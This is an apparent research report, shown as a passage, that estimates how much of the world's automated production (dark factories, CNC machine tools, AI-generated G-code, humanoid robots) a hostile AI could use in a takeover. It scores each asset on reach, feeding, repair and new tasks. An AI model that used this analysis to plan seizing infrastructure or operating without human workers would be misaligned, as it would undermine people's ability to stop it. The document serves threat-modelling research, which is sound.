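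The grades mostly measure how digital a factory is. Under the official criteria, *智能工厂梯度培育要素条件* (2025), a basic factory has to collect its core data in real time, automate its key production steps, and manage production and business with information systems. Chongqing sets numerical thresholds for these requirements in *2026年重庆市基础级智能工厂（数字化车间）和先进级智能工厂条件* (2026). Digitally controlled machines must make up 60% of a factory's equipment, and 70% of its key steps must be under numerical control. The higher grades add simulation, company-wide planning, and more AI. The "scenarios" in the table are typical uses of the technology, such as scheduling a workshop or predicting breakdowns, and the ministries list 40 of them.

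A factory with thousands of workers on its lines could reach the top grade, "leading", under the national criteria. The criteria come with 21 performance indicators, including defect rates, energy use, and the number of AI models in the factory, but none measures how many people work on the floor or how long the plant can run without them. The closest is output per worker. The criteria for the leading grade do call for processes with few or no people, but these are finance, marketing, product service and supply-chain management, which are mostly office work. One of the 40 scenarios is a workstation that people and robots share.

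The totals also grow too fast to be counts of unmanned plants. In January 2026, *智能工厂发展报告* (2026), from the state research institute CAICT, put the number of basic smart factories at 35,000. Eight months later it was above 56,000. An increase of 21,000 in that time is possible if firms only have to fill in a self-assessment, but not if they have to build or convert unmanned factories.

### How many dark factories there are

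No government or trade association appears to publish a count of dark factories, which run with no workers on the production floor, and observers disagree widely about how common they are. A post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, *The Economist Wrecks Its Limited Credibility in Article on Dark Factories*, criticizes The Economist for treating unmanned production as something still to come. It argues that China already has many dark factories and that Western car executives are frightened of them. The criticism is partly fair, because The Economist used two Siemens plants in Bavaria as its glimpse of the future and didn't discuss China's unmanned plants.

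The blog's evidence doesn't justify its confident tone. It relies on press stories, videos and a market report that values the world's "dark factories market" at $119 billion in 2024. That figure doesn't show how many dark factories exist, and the report attributes the market's growth to robots and guided vehicles, which ordinary plants also buy. The post acknowledges that China has no dark factory for whole cars yet, which is hard to reconcile with Changan's title. It still claims that plants without workers already make most of the components, but the support it cites is "many stories".

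Erik Nieves takes the opposite view in *The ‘Dark Factory’ Myth* (2026), arguing that even the most automated car plants need people to install flexible parts, deal with unexpected defects and adjust the process when a new model starts. Nieves has a commercial interest in this conclusion as the head of Plus One Robotics, which sells warehouse robots that people supervise remotely. But the argument is consistent with what Changan's own engineer told the conference and with Tesla's experience. Nieves also allows that fully autonomous plants may exist "in limited cases", so the claim is much weaker than the word "myth" suggests.

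Experts inside China are divided as well. *China's smaller manufacturers look to catch the automation wave* (Teng, 2025) reports that Ni Jun, a mechanical engineer at Shanghai's Jiaotong University, thinks full automation is already feasible in many sectors. Zhou Yuxiang, whose company sells software to factories, expects them to "always be hybrid". *工业智能创新发展报告* (2026), published in March by the state institute CAICT, describes widespread dark factories, which need almost no human intervention, as a possible future for manufacturing.

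Much of the disagreement is about definitions. China, Japan and Germany all have many dark factories if the term covers any workshop where machines make parts overnight unattended. In *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, Singh (2026) finds the convincing cases in cells that make one part for weeks on end. Very few factories are confirmed to meet a stricter definition, under which the entire plant turns deliveries into finished goods with nobody on the floor. Xiaomi's plant narrowly fails to meet it because people load components and move the phones to packaging. The stricter definition is the relevant one for an AI's starting base, because a workshop that cuts parts overnight is of little use if the next workshop needs people to assemble them.

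Factories with no workers on the production floor make up a small share of Chinese industry, even on a generous guess. China has about 515 smart factories graded excellent or leading, and roughly half a million industrial firms large enough for the government to count. The guess assumes that all 515 factories run without workers on the floor, though the grading criteria give no reason to think so.

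Most manufacturers are far from running without workers on the production floor. Teng visited a printing company outside Shanghai where workers feed sheets of instruction manuals into folding machines by hand. Until two years earlier, it had tracked orders with pen and paper, and managers ran around the building to pass on information. Now workers scan codes that update a screen in the owner's office. The owner would like to automate but can't afford much of the equipment, so people still check the finished products. Firms like this print labels and manuals for electronics makers, so a highly automated plant can depend on suppliers that are hardly automated.

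Younger firms with advanced products also have workers on the production floor. At Neolix, which builds driverless delivery vans north of Shanghai, a robot arm moves each half-finished van while workers calibrate its cameras. An AI at war might well want these vans, but people still help build them.

### The four tests applied to dark factories

Dark factories probably do better than ordinary plants on *reach*. Their machines take orders from central software, so an AI that controlled the software would control the carts, the arms and the stock records together. At Guanbaoshan, commands already travel two kilometres to the mills. Central control also helps an owner stop a hostile AI, because cutting one link or the power idles the whole plant.

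*Feeding* the machines is better automated inside the building than at the gate, where materials arrive. At FANUC, an automated warehouse supplies the lathes that make motor parts, and robots load and unload them. Such a plant can run until the warehouse is empty, which may take days. Then it needs a delivery from a supplier that is still working, and a person or machine to unload the lorry. Car plants are harder to keep supplied because they need thousands of different parts.

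An AI could take over some of the *repair* work that keeps people in these plants. Singh notes that monitoring software in many factories can report a fault but can't act on it, so somebody has to be awake to read the screen. An AI could do that all night and slow a machine down before it broke. But when FANUC's system sends an alarm to an engineer's phone, the fault may be a snapped cable or a part stuck in a gripper, which somebody has to fix in person.

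Dark factories are worst at new tasks. Engineers can remove the workers only once every part arrives in a known position, every gripper fits it, and every buffer is the right size, and a new product undoes much of that. Changan's plans to add just one more car model to its Chongqing plant included new pressing dies, new welding stations, at least ten more painting robots and two new warehouses of about 11,000 square metres each.

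Robots are easier to move to a new job when it resembles the old one. The Economist reports that Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, switched robots from fitting the home button on older models to installing microchips. Both jobs consist of putting a small, light part in an exact place.

The goods that dark factories already make would vary in value to an AI. FANUC's robots and the heavy parts cut in Shenyang's workshops would be valuable as they are. Guanbaoshan would supply ground iron ore, which is useless without a working steelworks. Xiaomi's plant would supply phones, and perhaps drone circuit boards of about the same size as a phone's, as long as someone kept loading the component reels.

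## Computer-controlled machine tools

A dark factory is hard to switch to a new product because this requires new dies, grippers and fixtures. Factories make most of these with machine tools, which also make the gears in a robot's joints, the barrels of guns and the parts of other machine tools. People in China call them "industrial mother machines". An AI that wanted machinery nobody had built before would have to start with machine tools.

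### What the machines do

A lathe spins the workpiece against a cutting tool to make round parts such as shafts and bolts. A mill spins the cutter and moves it across a clamped block to make housings and brackets. A mill that changes its own cutters is called a machining centre. A grinder uses an abrasive wheel to take thousandths of a millimetre off surfaces that have to fit almost perfectly. A press squeezes metal between two shaped steel blocks called dies. Presses are fast, but each new shape needs new dies, which toolmakers cut on mills.

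The main buyers of computer-controlled lathes are general machine shops and makers of aircraft parts, cars, trucks and medical devices, according to IBISWorld's *Global CNC Lathes & Turning Centers Procurement Price, Data and Insights*. Many of these firms could make weapon parts without buying new machines.

A numerically controlled machine follows a program, usually written in a language called G-code. One line might specify a straight cut to a point 40 mm along and 25 mm across, at 300 mm a minute. The controller divides the line into tiny steps and drives the motors through them. Sensors measure the actual position many times a second, and the controller corrects any error. A basic mill moves along three axes. A five-axis machine can also tilt the cutter or the workpiece, so it can cut more sides of a part before anyone has to turn it over.

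Early controllers read their programs from punched tape. According to the software company Dassault Systèmes, programmers could send files directly from a computer to the controller from 1960, so remote programming of machine tools is much older than the internet.

### Perhaps five million under numerical control

No world census of machine tools appears to exist, so any total has to come from partial counts. Fraunhofer (2012), a German research organisation, estimated that the European Union had 3.5 million metalworking machine tools, of which 750,000 (21%) were computer-controlled (CNC). Italy's machine-tool association later surveyed factories with more than 20 workers. VareseNews' *L'età media delle macchine nell'industria metalmeccanica è la più alta* (2021) reports that these factories had 371,664 machines in 2019, including some robots, and that 54% were numerically controlled, which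 is about 200,000 machines, or 13 per factory.

The Italian share may be too high. To raise it from 32% in 2014, factories would have had to add about 100,000 numerically controlled machines in five years, but only about 60,000 machines of any kind were less than five years old. Owners fitted new controls to some old machines, but the survey's counting method may also have changed.

*CNC Facility Count*, an undated market estimate, gives 338,000 CNC machining sites worldwide, 86,000 of them in Europe. Fraunhofer's 750,000 machines come to about nine per European site. At that rate, there would be about 3 million machines worldwide. At the Italian figure of 13 machines per site, there would be 4.4 million.

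Sales of controllers suggest a higher total. FANUC (2022) announced that it had made its five-millionth CNC controller that February, and that 3 million of them dated from 2007 or later. The latest million had taken about four years. If FANUC kept up that pace, it made nearly 4 million from 2007 to the end of 2025. If all of those are still in use, and FANUC supplies half the world's controllers, a share often attributed to it, the world total is about 8 million. This is probably too high, because some of the older machines have been scrapped.

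The world has between 3 and 8 million numerically controlled machine tools. A reasonable middle figure is 5 million, which happens to match the number of industrial robots. Machine tools of all kinds probably number 15 million or more, and by a common industry estimate China alone had about 8 million of these in 2020. About a third of the world's machine tools would then be numerically controlled.

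The share is rising because buyers in rich countries have almost stopped ordering manual machines. Numerically controlled models made up 98.4% of the value of orders to Japanese makers in 2025, according to a survey by the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, *2025年数値制御(NC)工作機械生産実績等調査* (2026). The association's members built 41,855 numerically controlled machines that year and about 572,000 from 2015 to 2025.

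China builds far more machines, but much cheaper ones. *我国高档数控机床与机器人产业十年发展回顾及展望* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts China's 2025 output at 868,000 metal-cutting machines and 179,000 forming machines, including manual ones. Its figures for 2024 imply an average value of about $32,000 per machine. Japan's numerically controlled machines averaged about $175,000 in 2025. Any world total therefore mixes simple drilling machines with five-axis mills that can shape a turbine blade.

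Very little is known about how many machine tools are on a network. In the Italian survey, 5.6% of all machines were digitally connected to the factory's control and management systems in 2019, up from 2.5% in 2014. If all the connected machines were numerically controlled, they made up one in ten of the numerically controlled machines. At the same rate of growth, the share of all machines that are connected would have reached about 17% by 2026, but nobody seems to have measured the actual share.

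### One part through the shop

Suppose an AI needs an aluminium housing for the elbow of a new robot arm. It can design the housing entirely in software. It can also plan the *toolpath*, the route each cutter will follow. To do this, it chooses the operations and their order, the cutters, and the speed of each cut, then computes the movements and converts them to G-code for the particular machine.

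Loading a machine tool takes manual work. A worker saws a block from a bar, carries it to the mill and clamps it in a vice or fixture. The clamp has to hold the block against the force of the cutter without bending it or getting in the cutter's way. A robot can load and clamp a part that the shop makes repeatedly, as in Shenyang Machine Tool's workshops, but only after somebody has made jaws to fit the part.

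*Tool setting* is partly manual. Someone puts each cutter in a holder, measures its length and places it in the machine's magazine, a rack from which the machine changes cutters automatically. An error of a millimetre in the recorded length makes the cut a millimetre too deep or too shallow. The machine can locate the block without help by touching its edges with a probe, and the controller then shifts the program to match.

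No one has to attend the *cutting* while it goes well. Software can monitor the load on the motor and stop the machine before a worn cutter snaps. Coolant washes the metal shavings, called *chips*, onto a conveyor that drops them in a bin. But soft metal can come off in long strings that wrap around the cutter, and a person usually has to pull them free.

The probe can also *measure* the finished surfaces, although it can't detect errors in the machine's own axes. A bearing seat has to be very exact, so somebody carries the part to a separate measuring machine. Software can run that machine and interpret the results. *Unloading* is manual again unless the shop has a robot. Most parts then go back into a clamp so the mill can cut another side.

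### Machining programs written by AI

Until recently, language models were poor at writing machining programs. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 wrote more correct toolpaths than its predecessor but could handle only simple operations such as drilling.

Today's models do much better. *MillBill* (2026), a study published in November by researchers in Russia, tested several coding agents on 100 parts from GrabCAD, an online design library. Each agent received the shape of the part, the starting block, the material and a list of cutters, and had to return a complete G-code program for every side it machined. A simulator ran the programs and measured how much of each part's surface ended up within 0.1 mm of the design.

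| System | Surface within 0.1 mm of the design | Surface cut too deep |
|---|---|---|
| MillBill, with a small open model | 97.4% | 0.5% |
| MillBill, without a language model | 97.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% | 4.8% |
| The same small open model, writing its own code | 7.9% | 39.0% |

In MillBill, the language model chooses the operations, cutters and speeds. Geometric software computes the movements, simulates the cut and reports the errors, and the system can build each program up to three times. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 had a budget of $2 per part and got no feedback from the simulator, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. MillBill scored 95.6% with only one build, and GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of it at a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm. MillBill also did nearly as well without a language model,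 using only a standard plan and the geometric software. For parts like these, conventional software can already do most of the programming.

The scores are averages of the share of each part's surface that was machined correctly, so they are hard to convert into a number of usable parts. A housing that is 97% right is scrap if the mill has cut too much metal from the bearing seat, although leftover metal can be removed in another pass. The tests were also all simulated, and the simulation left out clamps, vibration, bending and worn cutters.

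Lee (2026) points out in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* that a program that is correct in simulation can still crash a real machine if somebody has changed the clamps or supplied a larger block. Lee wants an independent check of every program before it runs. Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen (2025) write in *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* that the code also has to suit the individual machine and the settings on its display. An AI with a camera in the workshop could check most of these things itself, but it would need somebody to move a misplaced clamp.

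MillBill's plans also give an idea of how much handling remains. The 100 parts needed 430 set-ups, or more than four each. A worker only has to clamp the block for the first set-up of each part, but has to turn the part and clamp it again for each of the other 330. When only one set-up was allowed, from above, the score fell to 66.4%. MillBill took an average of 16 minutes to process a part, and a worker could easily take longer than that to do four rounds of clamping.

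### How long a machining centre runs alone

Workshops that want to run overnight often use pallets, steel plates that carry clamped blocks in and out of the machine. Workers load the pallets by day while the machine is cutting. A machining centre with 24 loaded pallets and a 45-minute cycle runs for 18 hours if no tool breaks.

Cutters wear out too. In an invented but plausible case, the part takes ten different cutters, and each lasts for 12 parts. A magazine with 20 places holds two of each cutter, enough for 24 parts. The owner could add a robot loader with a rack of 96 blocks, a bigger magazine, or both.

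| Blocks waiting | Places in the magazine | Parts before the cutters wear out | Unattended endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24, on pallets | 20 | 24 | 18 hours |
| 96, with a robot loader | 20 | 24 | 18 hours |
| 24, on pallets | 60 | 72 | 18 hours |
| 96, with a robot loader | 60 | 72 | 54 hours |
| 96, with a robot loader | 120 | 144 | 72 hours |

Adding both the robot and the 60-place magazine triples the run to 54 hours, not far from the 66 hours at MTU's airfoil line, but adding only one of them doesn't lengthen the run at all. The run may end sooner if metal chips fill the bin before the blocks run out. If each part sheds 3 kg of chips, 96 parts leave almost 300 kg.

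Small faults are more likely to stop a longer run. If each part has a 1 in 200 chance of a snapped cutter or a jam, the machine has an 89% chance of finishing 24 parts but only a 62% chance of finishing 96.

Major breakdowns matter less over a few days. Xu (2022), in *大力发展高端装备制造业*, quotes an official at China's industry ministry who said that the average time between failures of the country's high-end CNC machines had risen from 600 hours to 2,000. At a constant failure rate, a machine that averages 2,000 hours between failures has a 96% chance of running for 72 hours without a failure and a 70% chance of running for 30 days without one. Older and cheaper machines probably do worse.

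### Cheap designs and scarce machines

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, expects AI to transform manufacturing mainly by designing specialised machinery. In *Toward deep automation*, published on AI Prospects, he compares 1,000 general-purpose robots with a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. If a product takes 1,000 motions, the robots and the chain make it at the same rate when they move at the same speed. But if each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times faster, the chain makes 1,000 times as many products per dollar spent on equipment.

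Factories already use such chains for goods they make by the million, but for little else, because somebody has to design every device and make its parts. Drexler thinks AI will take over the design and that CNC machine tools and 3D printers can then make one-off parts with little labour. The essay's example is a Chinese company that says AI engineering cut the cost of a chess-playing robot arm from about $40,000 to $1,000. The figures are the company's own and the arm is close to a toy, but MillBill's results also support the idea that programming need not be the obstacle.

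An AI would still need time on the machines. If a chain of 1,000 devices needs five special metal parts per device, and each part takes an hour to cut, the cutting would take 5,000 machine-hours. One machining centre running 18 hours a day would take about nine months, and 50 of them would take under six days. Somebody would then have to assemble the chain. Drexler considers automating this kind of assembly unimportant because it happens only once per machine. That reasoning is weaker at the start of a conflict, because all the new machinery would still need assembling.

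In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects AI to bring very rapid industrial growth after a slow start. Binder argues that autonomous robots are still rare and that the machine tools for making more of them are scarce, but gives no figures for the shortage. Machine-tool makers do have some slack. Members of the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) built 38% fewer numerically controlled machines in 2025 than in 2018, and they had 6,584 in stock, about two months' shipments. Machine tools are scarce relative to what a sudden wave of robot-building would need.

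Making more machine tools requires machine tools. AMT's *International News From the Field* (2026), from an American trade association, describes a Chinese company's plan to spend $279 million on a factory that will make 500 CNC machine tools a year. The equipment it plans to buy includes machining centres, grinders and lathes. The factory's annual output would equal 0.01% of the world stock of 5 million.

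Drexler's and Binder's views are mostly compatible. AI may make designs almost free, but machines can be built only as fast as existing tools can cut the parts and workers can assemble them. An AI with many machine tools and willing workers could benefit from Drexler's approach within weeks, but without the workers it could not turn its designs into machines.

### Reach, new tasks, feeding and repair

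If a tenth of 5 million numerically controlled machines were connected in 2019, an AI might reach 500,000 of them. If the share has tripled since, it might reach 1.5 million. The rest get their programs from a memory stick or from someone typing at the control panel. Even on a connected machine, an operator often has to close the door and press the start button. Ownership is also scattered. Small and medium-sized firms bought 63%, by value, of the machines that Japanese makers sold in Japan in 2025. If an AI acted against the owners' will, someone in each of many workshops could stop the machines.

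Machine tools adapt to *new tasks* far better than robot arms or dark factories do. A machining centre that made pump housings yesterday can make drone parts today, given a new program, suitable cutters and blocks of metal, and perhaps new jaws for the clamp. Single-purpose machines are rare, making up 323 of the 41,855 that JMTBA's members built in 2025. The main limits are the size of the part, the precision of the machine and the hardness of the metal. Presses are much less flexible because of their dies.

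Most machine tools would fail at *feeding*. In the Italian survey, 13.5% of the machines had some automation of their own, 12.6% belonged to lines that handled tools, fixtures or materials automatically, and 5.6% were digitally connected. Even if these groups don't overlap, more than two thirds of the machines had none of these features. Most would stop after finishing the part already in the clamp, usually within minutes or hours.

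Machine tools can help with repairs by cutting many of the spare parts that they and other machines need, but they can't make every part. Chen and colleagues report that China still imports high-precision bearings and position sensors for its best machines, and according to AMT, China spent $1.05 billion on foreign control systems in 2025. Older machines need repairs more often, and the average machine in the Italian survey was over 14 years old. A mechanic would have to take the machine apart before installing any new part.

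## Humanoid robots: numbers built, work done and forecasts

Humanoid robots could in principle work in existing factories, because engineers designed those factories for people. They could do jobs that require hands and walking between machines, such as clamping a block in a mill or pulling a jammed piece out of a gripper. The same robot might also load a press, empty a lorry and change a worn hose, so an AI with enough humanoids could keep its other machines running after the workers had left. So far few humanoids exist, and very few of them do factory work.

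### How many humanoids exist

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The bank Morgan Stanley's range was 13,000 to 16,000, according to *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026). Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ much more. The first three in the table come from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) and the last from *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

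| Who made the estimate | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, a market research firm | 19,100 | world |
| Counterpoint Research, a market research firm | over 22,000 | world |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese industry body | over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| A national Chinese industry group for humanoids | over 40,000 | China, said to be 97% of the world total |

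The two research firms' world totals probably differ because Counterpoint counts robots on wheels and Smart Analytics Global does not. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global ranks the Chinese maker Unitree first, with 5,900 robots, so it must have counted fewer than that for Unitree's rival AgiBot. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted 9,700 for AgiBot, or 43.1% of the market. The firms' counts for AgiBot differ by more than their world totals do. Some of AgiBot's robots have two arms and a human-like torso on a wheeled base, and a firm that counts only robots with legs would leave those out.

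The Chinese industry bodies' totals are harder to explain. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, and a national body may count small ones that foreign analysts miss. It may also count robots that have been built but not yet sold. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and recorded sales of 5,215, so counting unsold robots could add about 10% to a total but couldn't double it. 廖 notes that the report with the highest figure doesn't disclose how it counted shipments. Industry bodies also have an interest in reporting large numbers.

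The low estimates may miss some robots too. Unitree announced in August 2026 that it had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids since its first model in 2023. Even if it had built 2,000 before 2025, which is a guess, it must have built some 10,000 in the first seven and a half months of 2026. At a steady pace, it would have built more than 8,000 by the end of June, well above the 5,900 that Smart Analytics Global counted as shipped. The gap may be because output jumped in July, or because a few thousand robots were still in warehouses.

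AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September, which brings the two companies' total to about 38,000. Counterpoint estimates that they have about three quarters of the market. This implies that all makers together had built around 50,000 humanoids by the end of the summer, or one for every hundred industrial robots.

Smart Analytics Global and the national industry group both report that Chinese firms made about 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, although their totals differ by a factor of two. Firms from all other countries made the remaining 3%, or between about 570 and 1,240 robots. These firms include the American makers Figure, Agility and Tesla, which shipped only a few hundred robots each in 2025, according to Stanciuc. The 97% share counts robots by where their makers are based, and some of them have gone to customers outside China.

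Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had started making its humanoid, Optimus, on a production line in Fremont, California. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that most of a line designed for a million robots a year is in place. But Elon Musk expects the line to take at least another year to reach full speed, about 20,000 robots a week, and doesn't expect to deliver robots to other companies until around the end of 2027. Parts of the design are still changing. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) points out that Tesla published no output figure and left the entry for Optimus capacity blank in its quarterly results. Tesla's early output will mostly produce data, because the company plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in a training programme.

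### Research, shows and trial production lines

Denain and Rivière write that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because most of the robots can't do much useful work. Unitree's customers are universities, tourist attractions and companies running industrial trials. One AgiBot robot demonstrates the tea ceremony at a theme park in Zhuhai. Nobody seems to publish a reliable breakdown of the world's humanoids by use, but probably a few thousand at most do paid factory work.

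The known factory orders are small. *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) describes a deal for nearly 100 wheeled AgiBot robots at a car-parts plant in Sichuan and calls it China's first large-scale commercial deployment of this kind. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025. Some of its robots have sorted, carried, assembled and inspected parts on trial lines. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports that factories are taking a growing share of shipments.

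In a press release carried by the news agency AAP, AgiBot gives unusually detailed figures for its G2 robot on a tablet production line. Each operation takes 19 to 20 seconds, the line handles up to 310 units an hour, and more than 99.9% of operations succeed. AgiBot integrated the robots into the line within 36 hours and needed no custom tooling. The system had run for over 140 hours, and stoppages had taken up less than 4% of the time.

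These figures come from the seller. If they are right, the robots can already do a repetitive handling job about as reliably as a factory needs. But 140 hours is less than six days, which is too short to show how often motors or hands wear out. The seller also reports "minimal human intervention" without saying how much. At 3,000 units a shift, a 99.9% success rate still leaves about three failures for a person or machine to deal with.

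### Eight hours of sorting at Xiaomi

The best-documented trial of humanoids in a car factory is at Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) reports that two humanoids worked there for three hours in March 2026. They put self-tapping nuts on cast floor sections at the line's fastest pace, one section every 76 seconds, and succeeded 90.2% of the time, according to Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026).

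By July the success rate at this station had risen to 98%, according to Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The robots also had two new jobs in the area that supplies final assembly, sorting the side covers of centre consoles and folding returnable boxes, and succeeded 90% of the time at both. Workers at the nut station are only one percentage point better than the robots, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026).

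A robot that succeeds 98% of the time fails twice as often as a worker who succeeds 99% of the time. In a three-hour run at 76 seconds per section, or about 142 sections, the robot would fail on about three and the worker on one or two. The robot has a 6% chance of finishing the run without a failure, compared with 24% for the worker. Recovering from a failure matters even more. A worker who drops a nut picks up another one, but a robot that can't do this stops the line or sends on a bad part.

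Xiaomi's latest result is therefore more interesting than the 98%. In November the company announced that its robots had worked an eight-hour shift for the first time, sorting side covers, and had met the station's full-day production requirement while correcting their own errors (Gasgoo, *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress*, 2026). The robots did a *feeding* job, moving covers from storage bins to racks. The covers are hard to grip because they are flexible.

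Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, reports that two humanoids sorted covers alongside driverless carts, and that Xiaomi did not disclose how many covers were sorted or the success rate. If the station kept the line's 76-second pace, the robots handled about 380 covers in eight hours. At July's 90% success rate, about 38 attempts would have failed. The robots must have improved a lot since July or recovered from most of their mistakes.

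Xiaomi says nobody had to intervene during the shift, which would be a change from July, when *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* (Parolari, 2026) reported that the robots still needed human help. The company hasn't published records that would let outsiders check. After the March trial, eWeek's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock* listed the missing information, including how often operators stepped in, how long the robots ran between faults, and how they coped with worn or misaligned parts. Most of this is still unknown.

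The robots' batteries apparently last about three hours. According to a blog post that Maxam cites, the robots charged twice during the shift, after 3 hours 2 minutes and again after 6 hours 3 minutes. It is unclear whether they plugged themselves in. If they did, the battery limits how much they can do in a day but not how long they can work unattended.

Makers also rarely disclose how often people control their humanoids remotely. Tesla staff helped control the Optimus robots that mingled with guests at a company event in October 2024, and Musk now promises a video of Optimus doing things nobody programmed in advance. Remote control makes a robot look more capable than its software is. It might also be useful to an AI, which could move the robot's arms through the same link a person uses, if it were good enough at controlling them.

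### How fast production could grow

Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Demand for robots would be almost unlimited, but manufacturers would still need factories and parts. The study assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. It leaves out robots that build robots, and any speed-up from a superintelligent AI in charge.

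Production of humanoid robots has recently doubled every six months. At that rate it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. The researchers distrust this figure because early growth from a tiny base is easy and today's buyers mostly aren't paying for useful work. They assume that the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027, when output reaches a rate of roughly 200,000 a year, and that the demand shock follows.

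One estimate of how fast robot production could then grow is based on history. In the Second World War, the yearly growth factor of American fighter plane production rose from 1.25 to 2.8, and that of Soviet tank production rose from 1.32 to 1.91. In the most comparable cases, a shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Robot production that doubles every nine months grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a similar shock would raise that factor to between 3.5 and 5.5. At those rates, production would rise from 200,000 robots a year to roughly 9 to 34 million a year after three years, which the study gives as 10 to 30 million.

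The study also estimates the time, factory space and labor needed to manufacture humanoids. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and more typically 10 to 12. In most Western countries it takes over two years, although converting an existing car plant takes only 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

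Most humanoid parts are plentiful. For example, a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the world's supply of cameras. The scarce part is the precision *reducer*, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. The study's typical humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so the current supply of each type is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year.

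That ceiling assumes every one of these gears goes into a humanoid. Many go into industrial robot arms, so the real limit is lower. That limit could also fall by two thirds or more if makers adopt complicated hands such as Tesla's, which have about 50 small motor units each. But makers can expand the supply. Making reducers doesn't require clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, and consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible with one.

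Considering factory and gear capacity together gives lower estimates than the wartime comparison. Makers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. By the end of 2030, they could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million a year looks plausible if gear makers expand aggressively. Making more than 15 million a year would take unusual luck and probably simpler robots.

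How well the study's estimate applies to an AI takeover depends on who runs the expansion. An AI in charge might plan the factories faster and find substitutes for scarce gears, so the study may underestimate what it could build. But an AI that had lost its human workers would lack the 80,000 to 160,000 people in the study's plan. The estimate fits best if people build the robots before any conflict, believing they are serving a market.

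### Earlier forecasts and what happened

Forecasts have been both too high and too low. Tesla's targets have mostly been far too high. The oldest ones in the table come from *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (New Market Pitch, 2026), a market-research vendor's page. The 2024 targets come from *Tesla's humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later* (Morris, 2024). *Tesla's Optimus Robot Output Hits Only Hundreds, Missing 5,000-Unit Target* (Particle.news, 2025) covers 2025, and *Tesla again postponed the presentation of the Optimus V3 robot* (UNN, 2026) covers the target from spring 2026.

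| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Thousands of robots in factories by the end of 2023 | Missed |
| Robots working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 (set in April 2024) | Musk moved the date to 2025 three months later |
| 5,000 robots in 2025 | A few hundred |
| High production for other companies in 2026 (set in July 2024) | Now expected around the end of 2027, with no large sales that year |
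| Production in Fremont from late July or August 2026 | Tesla announced the start in October |

The robots' hands caused much of the delay. In 2025 unfinished robots piled up waiting for hands and forearms, and in June Tesla stopped buying parts to redesign the robot. Tesla's managers still call the hand the hardest piece of hardware. Musk has become more cautious, and warned in January 2026 that early production would be "agonizingly slow," according to Fortune (2026). Tesla missed its latest target by only a couple of months, which is some reason to take its current targets more seriously, though not its plan for 10 million robots a year in Texas, which has no date.

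Analysts, by contrast, have underestimated Chinese makers. Morgan Stanley expected them to ship 28,000 humanoids in 2026 and has since raised its forecast to 50,000 (Liao 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Even on the lowest count, Chinese firms shipped about 18,500 in the first six months, two thirds of the original forecast for the year. The Epoch AI trend has been fairly accurate so far. If makers built 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and output doubled every six months, they would have built about 21,000 in the first half of 2026, which is between the two research firms' estimates.

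Banks' forecasts for 2030 also look modest now, given that output has recently been quadrupling each year. In early 2024, Goldman Sachs predicted shipments of about 250,000 humanoids in 2030 and 1.4 million in 2035. In 2025, Bank of America predicted 1 million in 2030 and 10 million in 2035. If shipments reach 50,000 in 2026, they would have to grow about 50% a year to meet Goldman's 2030 forecast and slightly more than double every year to meet Bank of America's.

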